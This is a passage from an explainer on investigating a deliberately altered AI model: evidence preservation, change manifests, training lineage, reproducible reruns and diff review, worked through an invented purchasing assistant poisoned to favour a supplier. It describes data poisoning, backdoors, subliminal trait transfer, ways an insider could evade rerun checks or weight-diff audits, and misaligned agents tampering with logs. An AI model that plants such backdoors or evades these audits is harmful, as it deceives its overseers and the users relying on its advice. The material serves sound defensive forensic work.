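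For every copy, investigators compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Anyone can later recompute it to confirm that the copy hasn't changed. But the hash can't show what happened to the file before the investigators copied it.

Even a perfect copy of the weights may not reproduce the behavior. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that behavior can also depend on the sampling settings, the random seed (the number that starts the random choices), the routing, and the state of the documents and tools. Investigators should therefore ask the faulty version a fixed set of questions many times while it is still running, and save each answer with the exact time and settings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field lacks "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an answer and the exact version, configuration, documents and serving software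 that produced it. Without this link, a customer can prove what a chatbot answered on Tuesday but can't prove that the model examined on Friday is the same one.

### Rolling back without losing the faulty version

The quickest way to fix a faulty model is usually to roll back to an earlier version. But restarting the servers clears their memory, and automatic cleanup may then delete the files they were using. Hasty repairs can also make the remaining evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI repaired GPT-4o's prompt first and then the model, so users received answers from at least three combinations of prompt and model within a few days. A screenshot without an exact time could have come from any of them.

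A company can usually roll back and still keep most of the evidence. Loading an older set of weights doesn't require deleting the newer set. Before the rollback, engineers can stop sending users to one of the faulty servers, leave it running, and copy its memory. They can also suspend automatic deletion and save the settings, routing rules and document store. Investigators can keep testing the faulty version on the isolated server after users have the old one back.

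Keeping one server may not be enough. Each of Anthropic's 2025 faults affected only part of its service, so a server chosen at random could have been working correctly. Engineers should keep at least one server for each type of hardware and each configuration, including one known to have given a bad answer.

How long a company should delay the rollback depends on the harm the model is causing. If the model is giving dangerous medical advice, the company should restore the old version immediately, even if it loses evidence it hasn't copied. If the model slightly favors one supplier, it's probably worth taking an hour to copy the evidence carefully first.

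The rollback also changes the deployed version, so investigators need a record of who ordered it, who carried it out and what it replaced. An engineer who volunteers a quick fix is most likely being helpful, but someone who wanted the faulty version gone might make the same offer.

### Who should hold the evidence

At this stage, anyone who could have changed an affected component is a possible suspect. That usually includes the engineers who know the system best and would normally collect its logs. Someone who attends the team's meetings, as the ByteDance intern allegedly did, could learn what the team planned to examine next and alter it first.

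The company should give the evidence to custodians who can't change the systems under investigation, such as a security team from another department or an outside firm. Two custodians can copy the evidence together, compute the hashes and leave them with a third party, such as an outside lawyer. The custodians should log every transfer and keep the originals, while analysts work on duplicates. If a senior executive might be involved, the custodians should report to the board or to outside counsel. The logs will contain users' conversations, so the custodians should seal the full copy and open only the parts the investigation needs.

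The same restriction should apply to AI agents with permission to edit code, data or logs, so an agent that could have made the change shouldn't summarize the logs. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the main threats to a model's integrity, alongside human insiders, hostile states and terrorist groups.

Investigators still need the engineers to explain how the system works, but they can ask without handing over the original files. Keeping engineers away from the originals protects innocent ones from later claims that they altered the evidence, and it is not an accusation.

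### What a change manifest contains

Once the evidence is safe, investigators can list everything that changed. A change manifest is a signed list that links every difference between two versions to its approval ticket. Ideally, the company's release software writes each entry when the change is deployed. Otherwise, investigators have to compile the manifest afterward from code histories, tickets and logs.

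In an invented case, a company trains and runs a purchasing assistant, a chatbot that helps buyers compare suppliers. The deployed version favors a supplier called Northgate when users say they work for a public body, such as a city council, but the approved version didn't. Investigators preserve the deployed version 19 days after the approved version was signed off. The company has no manifest, so they compile one. The table shows their entry for a harmless change to the system prompt.

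| Field | Invented entry | What investigators can check |
|---|---|---|
| Component | System prompt | Which part of the deployed version changed |
| Old hash | 7c1e…09 | Whether the edit started from the file on record |
| New hash | b42a…f3 | Whether the servers ran exactly this file |
| Ticket | PA-118 | Who requested the change, and why |
| Stated scope | Add one line: give delivery times in working days | Whether the edit did only this |
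| Author | A product engineer's account | Which account made the edit |
| Approvers | Two managers' accounts, with times and the hash each approved | Whether the right people approved this exact content before deployment |
| Tests | Standard purchasing questions, passed, with the hash tested | Whether the tests covered the final version |
| Deployment time | Day 4, 14:10, all servers | Whether the behavior changed before or after |
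| Signature | Both investigators, day 20 | Whether anyone has altered the entry since |

The two hashes connect one entry to the next. If the prompt had hash b42a…f3 after this edit, the next entry for the prompt should begin with the same hash. If it begins with a different one, somebody changed the prompt in between and the manifest is incomplete.

The entry should state the scope in the wording the approvers saw, because people can often edit a ticket later. It should also include the hash of the content they approved. An approver may have read a draft on Monday, and the author may have deployed a longer file on Wednesday under the same ticket number. If the hashes of the draft and the deployed file are both on record, an investigator can find the mismatch in seconds.

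The author field identifies an account, which someone other than its owner may have been using. The signature protects the entry from later editing, but an entry compiled on day 20 is only as reliable as the tickets and logs the investigators copied, and an administrator may have been able to alter those.

### What the existing standards record

Several public standards can supply parts of a manifest. Most rely on attestations, which are signed statements that a given process produced a given output from given inputs. The open framework in-toto supports verifiable claims about any step in software production. Under its *Statement layer specification*, each statement identifies one or more files by hash, gives the type of claim, and usually adds details. The file's name is optional, and software matches the statement to the file by hash alone, so attestations still apply after a file is renamed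 but not after any change to its contents. The framework also allows new types of claim, so a company could probably define one for tickets and their scope.

SLSA is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software on its way from the programmer to the user. It recommends using in-toto's format to record the build, the process that turns source code into a program ready to run. The record identifies the service that ran the build and the instructions it received. It can also include start and finish times and list the other files the build used, with their hashes. But even at the highest current build level, this list only has to be complete on a "best effort" basis, so it may omit a library that another library brought in.

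SLSA's *Source* requirements cover the source code itself. At level 2, the system that stores the code must record who made each change, when, and which checks were in force. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch (a line of development, such as the one for public releases). They must approve the final revision, including anything the author adds during the review. Moving approved code to a different branch generally requires a new review. SLSA's example of an attack that a second reviewer might have caught is the one on the cryptocurrency service SushiSwap, in which a contractor with access to the code redirected funds to themselves.

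Investigators should also look for gaps in these protections. If someone turns a check off and later back on, the organization can only claim continuous protection from the time it was turned back on. Organizations may exempt trusted automated accounts from the two-person rule, so investigators need to check whether any AI agent is exempt. The rules also allow an organization to erase part of a code history for legal or privacy reasons without leaving a public record. In Git, a widely used system for storing code, each revision's identifier depends on the revisions before it, so erasing one changes the identifiers of all later revisions. Old copies on programmers' laptops will then no longer match the official history, and may still contain the erased change.

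These source requirements work best for text. SLSA requires the storage system to show reviewers a readable comparison of plain-text changes, but only recommends one for other kinds of file. A reviewer may therefore see a new line in a prompt but get no useful view of what changed in a compressed file of training examples. The requirements also don't cover prompts or settings that a product team keeps in an ordinary database.

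*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's format for signing a model's own files. The signer lists the hashes of the weights, configuration, tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) and, optionally, datasets, then signs the list. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the files came from that signer and haven't changed since. If they have changed, comparing the hashes shows which files are different. When the format came out in June 2025, its developers were still working on adding details such as the sources of the training data and the model's version.

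An AI bill of materials lists what an AI system is made of. In May the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on what such a list should contain. It should cover the system's components and how data flows between them, and give each model's version, producer, latest update date, the earlier model it came from, and a hash. The list should also include its own author, date and signature. An investigator can compare the list with what is running, but the working group describes such a list as "not sufficient" to secure the supply chain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

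The lists don't have to reveal private training data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends identifying each dataset and recording a cryptographic reference to it, such as a hash, without including the data. An auditor who later gets access to the data can confirm that it is the same dataset.

Many AI bills of materials have gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 that software had generated for models on Hugging Face. They had the correct structure and the basic required fields but were only moderately complete overall, and often lacked information about a model's intended use and technical limitations. A correctly formatted file can therefore still leave out much of what an investigator would want to know. The study covered publicly shared models, so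 it doesn't show what companies keep internally.

All these records can be accurate even if someone has tampered with the model. Suppose an insider adds examples to a data file before anyone computes its hash. The company then trains on the file, builds its software correctly and signs the resulting weights. Every hash and signature will be valid, because they confirm only that nobody changed the files afterward. Two-person review can help if the reviewers see and understand the additions. But none of these standards includes comparing the actual content of a change with the description its approvers relied on, so investigators have to do that themselves.

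### Matching each change to its ticket

Investigators first hash every component in the preserved copy of the deployed version and compare the hashes with those of the approved version. They then use the histories and logs to reconstruct each step between the two versions. Comparing only these two versions isn't enough, because ten edits to one file would look like a single difference. An edit that someone made on Tuesday and reversed on Thursday wouldn't show up at all, even if users had complained about its effects on Wednesday.

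Investigators look for a ticket approving each step. A hash or revision number in the approval is much stronger evidence of a match than a similar title or date, which could fit several changes if a team deployed them in the same afternoon. Investigators then compare the ticket's stated scope with the actual content, for example by counting the changed lines in a prompt or the records in a data file. They also check whether the approvers had the authority to approve the change and whether they approved it before it went live.

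It also helps to check that every approved ticket has a matching change. A ticket without one may mean that a server missed an update or that part of the record has disappeared.

Each change then has one of three outcomes:

- The content matches its ticket. Investigators can set the change aside for now, but they can't clear it completely. The ticket may describe the content correctly and still conceal its effect.
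- The content exceeds its ticket. Nobody approved the extra part, so it needs a closer look, although it may be an honest addition that the author forgot to mention. Content that is simply different from the description belongs here too.
- There is no ticket. The change may have come from an emergency, an automatic process or an outside supplier, or someone may have avoided the approval process on purpose.

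### The 63 differences in the invented case

In the invented purchasing assistant example, investigators find 63 differences in 19 days. The differences include changes to the data behind the new weights and to the parts that run on the servers. All but three have tickets.

| Invented difference | Number | Ticket | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update | 1 | Yes | Matches, but depends on the data batches |
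| Data batches | 2 | Yes | One matches, one exceeds its ticket |
| Prompt or settings edits | 14 | Yes | All match |
| Code deployments | 43 | Yes | All match |
| Emergency edit | 1 | Only afterward | Innocent |
| Library that changed at build time | 1 | No | Innocent |
| Automatic experiment | 1 | No | Innocent |

The three changes without tickets look the most suspicious, so the investigators start with those. An engineer made the emergency edit at night, turning off a currency converter that had begun to return errors. She told her team and filed a ticket the next morning. A ticket written after the event is weaker evidence than one written before it, because its author already knows what needs explaining. But the error logs show that the converter was failing before she turned it off, and the edit changed nothing else.

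The invented company's build instructions specified the latest compatible version of the library, so the build picked up a new release from the publisher without anyone at the company changing the library. The investigators find that the company's copy has the same hash as the publisher's official release. Since an official release can also be malicious, they read the publisher's changes and find only a correction to how the library formats dates.

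The experiment came from a program that automatically tries small variations on some users. Managers had approved the program months earlier, but it didn't create a ticket for each trial. This trial varied the length of the assistant's summaries, and the program assigned users to it at random. According to the program's records, the trial didn't take a user's employer into account or change the order of suppliers.

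The suspicious change has a ticket. One of the two data batches consists of preference pairs, each with two answers to the same question and a label showing which is better. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. According to the ticket, the batch has 9,600 pairs, but the file the company trained on has 10,012, which is 412 more.

The mismatch could be innocent, since the round figure of 9,600 may have been an estimate or a supplier may have delivered extra pairs. The investigators don't yet know what the 412 pairs contain, whether the approvers opened the file, or whether the pairs have anything to do with Northgate. The mismatch also casts doubt on the weight update, because its ticket correctly lists both batches but the company trained the new weights on the larger file.

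The extra pairs could do harm even though they are only about 4% of the batch. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Those documents were part of a much larger collection of ordinary training text, and preference pairs may work differently, so the result doesn't show what 412 pairs would do.

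An investigator who checked only for missing tickets would have examined three innocent changes and overlooked this one. Counting the pairs revealed the mismatch only because the file had grown. If someone had replaced 412 of the 9,600 pairs and added none, the total would have matched the ticket, and the investigators would have needed the hash of the file the approvers saw to detect the change.

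## Tracing the weights back to data, code and training runs

Comparing hashes can prove that two weight files differ, but not why. Editing one weight out of a trillion changes the hash completely, and so does retraining the model. The hash also changes if an engineer saves the same weights in a different file format.

To explain the difference, investigators have to find out how the company made the new weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking whether developers follow rules on large training runs, treats the weights as the nearly deterministic result of the sequence of training data and the settings, including the random seed. Investigators who have those inputs can in principle repeat the training and see whether they get the same weights. A lineage record lists the inputs for one set of weights, along with the code and any earlier weights the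 training started from.

### The lineage record as a graph

The record is easiest to use as a graph. Each file is a point, identified by its hash, and each job, such as a filter or a training run, links the files it read to the files it wrote. Investigators can start at a suspect checkpoint and follow the links back through the training run, the data batches and the filters to the original sources.

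| Part of the record | What it should contain | What a gap could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Web address and date, or supplier and delivery, with a hash | A file that someone altered after it arrived |
| Filters and transformations | Program version, and the number of examples before and after | Examples that skipped the filter |
| Data batches | The examples the model saw at each step, in order | Undeclared or repeated examples |
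| Code | The exact revision, and the libraries on each machine | An altered library |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and similar choices, with any changes during the run | A temporary change in how strongly the model learned |
| Random seeds | The starting number for every random choice | A data order that someone picked for its effect |
| Starting checkpoint | A hash of the complete training state | A swapped model |
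| Resulting checkpoint | The same, plus a hash of the weights sent for release | An edit between training and release |

The hash of the weights at the start of fine-tuning should match the hash recorded at the end of pretraining, just as hashes should match from one entry to the next in a change manifest. Tian Keyu's former colleagues at ByteDance say files were altered. Comparing those files with the official versions would have revealed any such changes, provided the comparison ran on a machine the culprit couldn't control.

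*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) points out that a list of approved datasets can establish which datasets were eligible for training, but establishing which batches the company used requires a proof of the training itself.

In the invented purchasing assistant case, the investigators start with the deployed weights. The hash matches the checkpoint from the latest fine-tuning run, so nobody edited the file between training and release. The run started from the approved version's weights, and its code and settings match the ticket. That leaves the two data batches. One traces back to its source without a gap. The other is the file of 10,012 preference pairs, which a program merged from two smaller files, according to the job logs. The first had 9,600 pairs that had passed through the company's filters. The second had the 412 extra pairs, which had skipped the filters and had no recorded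 source.

The missing entry may be an honest omission, but the record could also be false. Someone who controlled the training job could have trained on a different file and logged the hash of this one. The investigators would have to rerun the training to rule that out.

### Data and scores that come from other models

Companies also train models on synthetic data, which other models write, so tracing a model's training data can lead back to another model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each example. They are particularly concerned about subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes innocuous examples unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on those examples acquires it. This only happens if both models derive from the same base model.

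A reviewer could read every one of those examples and find nothing wrong. But investigators with a good lineage record could see that the two models share a base, then check the generating model for the same behavior. Each synthetic example should therefore link to its prompt, its sampling settings and the hash of the model that wrote it. The generating model needs its own lineage record, because an insider may have tampered with it instead of the model under investigation.

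Reinforcement learning adds more inputs to trace, because something has to score the model's answers. This may be a reward model (a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer) or a grader (a program or model that follows scoring instructions). An insider could change the final model without altering any training questions by adding one line to a grader's instructions, such as one giving extra credit for recommending "established" suppliers. Scoring changes made in good faith can also have large effects, and OpenAI suspects this happened with GPT-4o.

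The lineage record should include each reward model's weights and training data, each grader's code and instructions, and how much each score counted toward the total. The company should also save the answers the model wrote during training and the scores they received, since the model may write different answers in a rerun.

### How much to store

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that companies might save some or all of the training state at every step, but they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the weights alone take up 2 terabytes (TB). To continue training, the company also needs the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. A common type of optimizer keeps a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages from earlier steps, each taking four bytes. Those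 12 bytes per weight add about 12 TB, so a full checkpoint takes about 14 TB. The table applies this to a run of 10,000 steps. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB.

| What the company keeps | Storage | What investigators can do |
|---|---|---|
| A full checkpoint after every step | 140 PB | Restart from any step |
| Only the weights after every step | 20 PB | Inspect any step, but not restart exactly |
| A full checkpoint after every 500th step | 280 TB | Restart from 20 points and rerun the steps between them |
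| Hashes, batch order and seeds, plus the starting checkpoint | About 14 TB | Rerun everything from the beginning |

Saving only the weights isn't enough for a rerun. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing a contractor's fine-tuning, explains that the next training step also depends on the optimizer's averages, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, a rerun can diverge from the original run even from the right weights.

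At 32 bytes each, the hashes for all 10,000 steps take up only 320 kilobytes. If each step uses 1,000 examples and each example has an 8-byte identifier, the batch order takes up 80 megabytes. But the company also has to keep the training examples, and rerunning everything takes as much compute as the original run.

Keeping every 500th checkpoint as well as the hashes is probably the best compromise. Investigators can then rerun one 500-step segment with 5% of the original compute and compare hashes after each step to find the first step where they differ. A short fine-tuning run produces far fewer checkpoints, so the company can save a larger share of them.

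### Why an honest rerun may not match

Comparing hashes works only if rerunning the training without tampering produces exactly the same weights, and with ordinary training it usually doesn't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

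A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that returns 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so a tiny difference in an early step carries into the later weights and changes their hash.

Changing the hardware can also change the final weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B*, a report from the AI company Gensyn, that different kinds of chip can draw different random numbers from the same seed. Standard data-loading software may also deliver the examples in a different order if the number of machines changes. An engineer who replaces several broken servers with fewer new ones could therefore change the weights without knowing it.

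A mismatch alone therefore proves nothing, and an insider can blame it on the hardware. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. Deterministic training would remove that excuse, because the same inputs on the same kind of machine would always give the same weights. Any mismatch would then mean the record is wrong or incomplete, or something went wrong in the original run or the rerun.

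Xia and colleagues achieved this for fine-tuning models with 7 to 14 billion weights. All 2,100 steps they reran matched exactly. Their method needs the same type of chip and the same software as the original run, and in their tests it slowed training of the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on text length.

Donaghy and colleagues also wanted results to match across different types of chip, a property they call reproducibility. They fixed the order of every sum, made the random numbers depend only on the seed and a position, and kept the sequence of data the same for any number of machines. They then trained a model with 1.6 billion weights, recording a hash at every step and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a single step on an ordinary computer and check for an exact match. But training was about five times slower than with optimized standard software.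 Partly for this reason, they used about a tenth as much text as the makers of a comparable model, and their model does worse on benchmarks.

A company investigating its own model may not need reproducibility across different types of chip, which mainly helps outside auditors with different equipment. If the company still has the type of chip it trained on, determinism is enough.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

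In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea of rerunning parts of a training run to prove that the training was done. A model's owner could use this to show that it had trained the model, for example after a theft, and to check training done by outsiders. The trainer regularly saves checkpoints and logs the data used between them. A verifier reruns some of the segments between checkpoints and accepts the log if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints. The researchers argued that faking a log would take at least as much computing as honest training.

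Later researchers found problems with accepting results that are merely close. The tolerance must allow for differences between chips, and *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints can fall within it. Xia and colleagues, citing *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), warn that an attacker can use the tolerance to shift a model gradually without failing a check. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes another weakness, forgeability. An attacker may be able to replace some logged examples with others that produce almost the same updates, so a log can pass a rerun and still list the wrong data.

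Proof-of-learning was also designed to stop people from faking a training run with less computation than real training takes. An insider who poisons a model has no need to save computation, because the company pays for the whole run.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a stricter test, proof-of-training-data, which is meant to establish what data a model learned from. They require the trainer to compute the random seed from the data itself:

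s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_n) ∘ r)

The random seed for training is computed by hashing the training examples together with a number the trainer picks. This seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single character in one example gives a new seed and a completely different order, so a trainer who swaps an example after training can't make the new data fit the old checkpoints.

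They also found a way to check whether a checkpoint is consistent with the training data. It relies on the fact that a model briefly becomes better at predicting text it has just trained on. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this effect was strongest at the next checkpoint. Checking 1% of the examples in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

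The check can show that a trainer skipped some of the declared data, but it can't find undeclared examples because the verifier doesn't have them to test. In the experiments, adding a lot of data to one segment caused a visible jump in the weights, and rerunning the segment confirmed the addition. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions and hidden backdoors could still escape detection. Their method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because it requires all the data in advance and the model generates much of that data during training. An insider would probably tamper through small additions, a hidden backdoor or reinforcement learning.

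### Newer tests of the training record

According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), proof-of-learning was not yet practical for large models or robust against attackers. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) makes progress on the overhead. Their system computes a small fingerprint of the weights at every training step and reruns a random 1% of the steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. When Liu and Sharma secretly added, removed or replaced training text in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, the system detected the changes almost every time.

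That result depends on how many training steps the attacker spreads the undeclared data across. If the system reruns each step with probability *p*, and the data affects *k* steps, the chance of rerunning at least one affected step is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 92% for 250 affected steps but only 1% for a single step. Liu and Sharma spread their attacks evenly over the run. An insider who put all the poisoned examples into one step would probably escape detection, although that might make the poisoning less effective.

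The practical version of their system also relies on a deliberately obscured program that runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate or modify this program, but an insider who administers those machines would have many opportunities to try.

Xia and colleagues tried a complete audit on a model with 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false report of the model's error at step 19, a false report of how much the weights had moved at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. A random check of ten steps rejected the run when it reached step 35. The audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363. They found the other two faults only by checking those steps directly.

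They also tested whether unusual training statistics could help an auditor choose which steps to check. In runs of 200 steps, the most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of 15 planted changes to the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. A training log that looks ordinary is therefore poor evidence that nobody interfered.

An investigator with a specific suspicion can test it directly instead of relying on random checks. In the invented case, the company could repeat the whole fine-tuning run from the approved weights with all 10,012 pairs. If training is deterministic and the result matches the deployed weights exactly, the investigators can be confident that no undeclared data went into the run. Retraining without the 412 pairs would instead test whether they caused the divergence.

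This remains mostly untested on the largest models. The biggest model in any of these three 2026 projects had 14 billion weights, about 1% of the size assumed in the storage example, and none of the tests used reinforcement learning.

### Harmful data with a perfect record

An exact rerun, like a valid hash or signature, can't show that the approved data was harmless. If the recorded files contain poisoned examples, the rerun will reproduce the poisoned model. Xia and colleagues say their system isn't meant to catch harmful data that the trainer has logged. An auditor would first have to recognize the harmful examples among hundreds of billions of tokens, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they claim that an auditor can be certain which biases their model may have.

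The harmful data may also come from outside the company. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories. They report that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, which let users get around the model's safety guardrails. A good lineage record would list the repositories and when each was downloaded. That would help investigators who already suspected one of the repositories, but it wouldn't have warned anyone beforehand.

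Inspecting the data can also fail to reveal poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne describe a technique, Phantom Transfer, for creating poisoned datasets that evade defenses even when the defender knows exactly what the attack targets.

In the invented case, even if the rerun succeeded, the investigators still wouldn't know where 412 pairs came from, so they have to open the file.

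## Reading the differences in code, prompts, data and weights

Investigators can use tickets and lineage records to work out where to look, but they still have to do a diff review, which means examining exactly what differs between two versions of code, prompts, data or weights. Code and prompts are the easiest to read because people write them for other people. Training data can be read one example at a time, but there is usually too much of it to read in full. Weights are only numbers, so investigators need special methods to interpret them.

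### Code and prompts

A comparison tool marks every line added to or removed from a program. The reviewer checks whether each marked line serves the purpose stated in the ticket, and looks most closely at the ones that don't. In the invented purchasing assistant case, none of the 43 code deployments or 14 prompt and settings edits refers to Northgate or uses information about the user's employer, so they are unlikely causes. But a changed line can also affect parts of the program that the comparison doesn't show.

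The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in March 2026 was hard to see because it arose from how Claude Code's handling of the conversation interacted with the API and the model's reasoning feature. When Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the original changes, Opus 4.7 caught the bug using related code repositories, while Opus 4.6 missed it. Anthropic is now adding support for extra repositories to its code reviews.

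This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug and two models, and Anthropic already knew that the changes contained a fault. It didn't report how many harmless lines each model flagged, and a reviewer that flags every change would also have caught this bug. A model that finds a fault also can't tell from the code whether the fault was deliberate. Still, rereading old changes takes little effort, so investigators should do it again whenever a better model comes out.

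A prompt is easier to read than code, but its effect is harder to predict. Few people reading Anthropic's instruction to keep final responses to 100 words would expect it to make the model write worse code, but according to Anthropic it did, in combination with other prompt changes. A reviewer who judged each line separately could therefore have approved them all. The company now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt.

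Reviewers should compare all the text that reached the model, not only the prompt file. xAI said the outdated instructions Grok received in July 2025 came from code, not from its published prompt. Reviewers should also use software to compare the files character by character, because some characters that reach the model are invisible on screen.

### Training data

Security tools can flag a modified line of code, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned training examples become part of what the model has learned and leave no obvious mark on the finished system. A few bad examples also become harder to find by sampling or by hand as datasets grow.

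The simplest check is to read a random sample. In the invented case, 100 pairs drawn at random from the merged file would include at least one of the 412 extra pairs more than 98% of the time, and about four on average. But a reviewer could read all four without noticing anything, because four supplier comparisons that each end in a sensible recommendation wouldn't stand out among 96 other pairs.

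A language model can read many more examples than a person can. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger had a model rate how concerning sampled conversations were, and its highest ratings became less reliable as the share of poisoned data fell. Their poisoned examples were concerning because they encouraged extreme acts. A poisoned example that only recommended buying paper from Northgate would probably get the lowest rating.

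Clustering can reveal patterns that no single example shows. A program converts each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups examples with similar numbers, and reviewers read a few from each group. A language model can also compare two collections of text directly. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model lists the properties that one model's answers have and other models' answers lack. It then summarizes clusters of similar differences and estimates how much more common each property is. Investigators could probably use the same procedure to compare two batches of training data.

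Investigators need to compare the right batches. In this invented case, they know from the job logs that the 412 pairs came from a separate file, so they compare that file with the 9,600 approved pairs. They also write down what the ticket leads them to expect. The ticket's purpose is to make supplier comparisons clearer, so the preferred answer should usually be the clearer one, whichever supplier it recommends.

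| Invented measurement | 9,600 approved pairs | 412 extra pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The user works for a public body | 6% | 100% |
| The answers compare Northgate with other suppliers | 9% | 100% |
| Where they do, the preferred answer recommends Northgate | 48% | 100% |
| The preferred answer is the clearer of the two | 94% | 52% |

The investigators found the problem by counting which answers the labels preferred. Clustering by topic would have shown a large group of questions from public bodies, which a company might well want. Any one of the preference pairs could pass review, since Northgate may be the best choice for a particular school or council. Together, the pairs closely match the divergence and have little to do with the ticket's purpose.

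That doesn't prove somebody set out to favor Northgate. The pairs could have come from a public-sector customer that already had a contract with the company, and an engineer could have merged the wrong file.

### Traits that the data never mentions

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated data, which lacks the kind of pattern that can be found in the invented pairs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines a model with 7 billion weights that had developed a preference for cats after other researchers trained it on sequences of numbers.

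The likely explanation is that everything a model writes carries slight statistical traces of its weights. When a second model with the same starting weights learns to imitate that output, its weights move toward those of the first model. This shift also affects behavior unrelated to numbers.

If another model wrote the 412 pairs, they could have carried a preference for Northgate without showing any pattern. Since the pairs have no recorded source, the investigators in this invented case would then have had to look for the preference in the weights.

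### Turning weight changes into words

Subtracting one weight file from another is simple, but the result is billions of mostly tiny numbers. Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, and no single weight stands for a supplier or a topic. The size of the change is also a poor guide to its effect, because two files with very different numbers can produce the same answers and a small change can have a large effect.

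Researchers get further by looking for patterns across many weights. A model stores its weights in matrices, which turn one list of numbers into another. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, subtract the old matrix from the new one and split the difference into separate parts:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

In each part, *v* is the pattern of internal signals that activates it, *u* is what the changed weights add to the model's computation, and σ is the strength of the effect. The researchers keep the four strongest parts of each matrix they examine. They translate each *u* into words by calculating which tokens it would make more probable. The best version of the method also accounts for how the model's later layers typically change the signal.

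The method was tested on five backdoored models with 4 billion weights each. One resembles the invented purchasing assistant. It answered normally unless a question concerned classical music, and then it usually mentioned whales. In 11 of 12 tests on variations of the five models, a word naming the planted behavior was among the method's ten top-ranked words.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a yardstick, not a detector, because they knew which word to look for. In one of their lists, "whale" came first, followed by "the" and "for". An investigator who didn't know to look for whales might still have noticed the word, but a less surprising one would be easy to miss. The researchers also found that a determined attacker can hide a backdoor from comparisons of the models' weights, or of what the models compute and predict. None of the methods they tested resisted every kind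 of evasion.

### Comparing activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it works through a text. Minder and colleagues compare the activations of two models in four steps:

1. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, unrelated to whatever the fine-tuning was about.
2. At a layer halfway through each model, they record the activations for the first five tokens of every text.
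3. For each of the five positions, they subtract the old model's activations from the new model's and average the result over all the texts.
4. They translate the average difference into words. They also add it to the new model's activations while it writes, to exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning taught.

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to each text and leaves what fine-tuning added across all of them. When the researchers exaggerated the difference in the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a "cozy cat coffee". The model's training data consisted of numbers, so nobody could have learned about its love of cats by reading them.

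In a test of how useful the activation results are, an AI agent based on GPT-5 used them to work out what each of 33 altered models had learned. The agent could also ask the models up to five questions. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the activation results. It received high grades for specific details on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

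But most of these models had trained intensively on one narrow subject. Mixing in unrelated text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces, and when there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, the agents mostly failed. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The invented case has about 23 approved pairs for every extra one, so this method could easily miss Northgate.

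### Shared dictionaries

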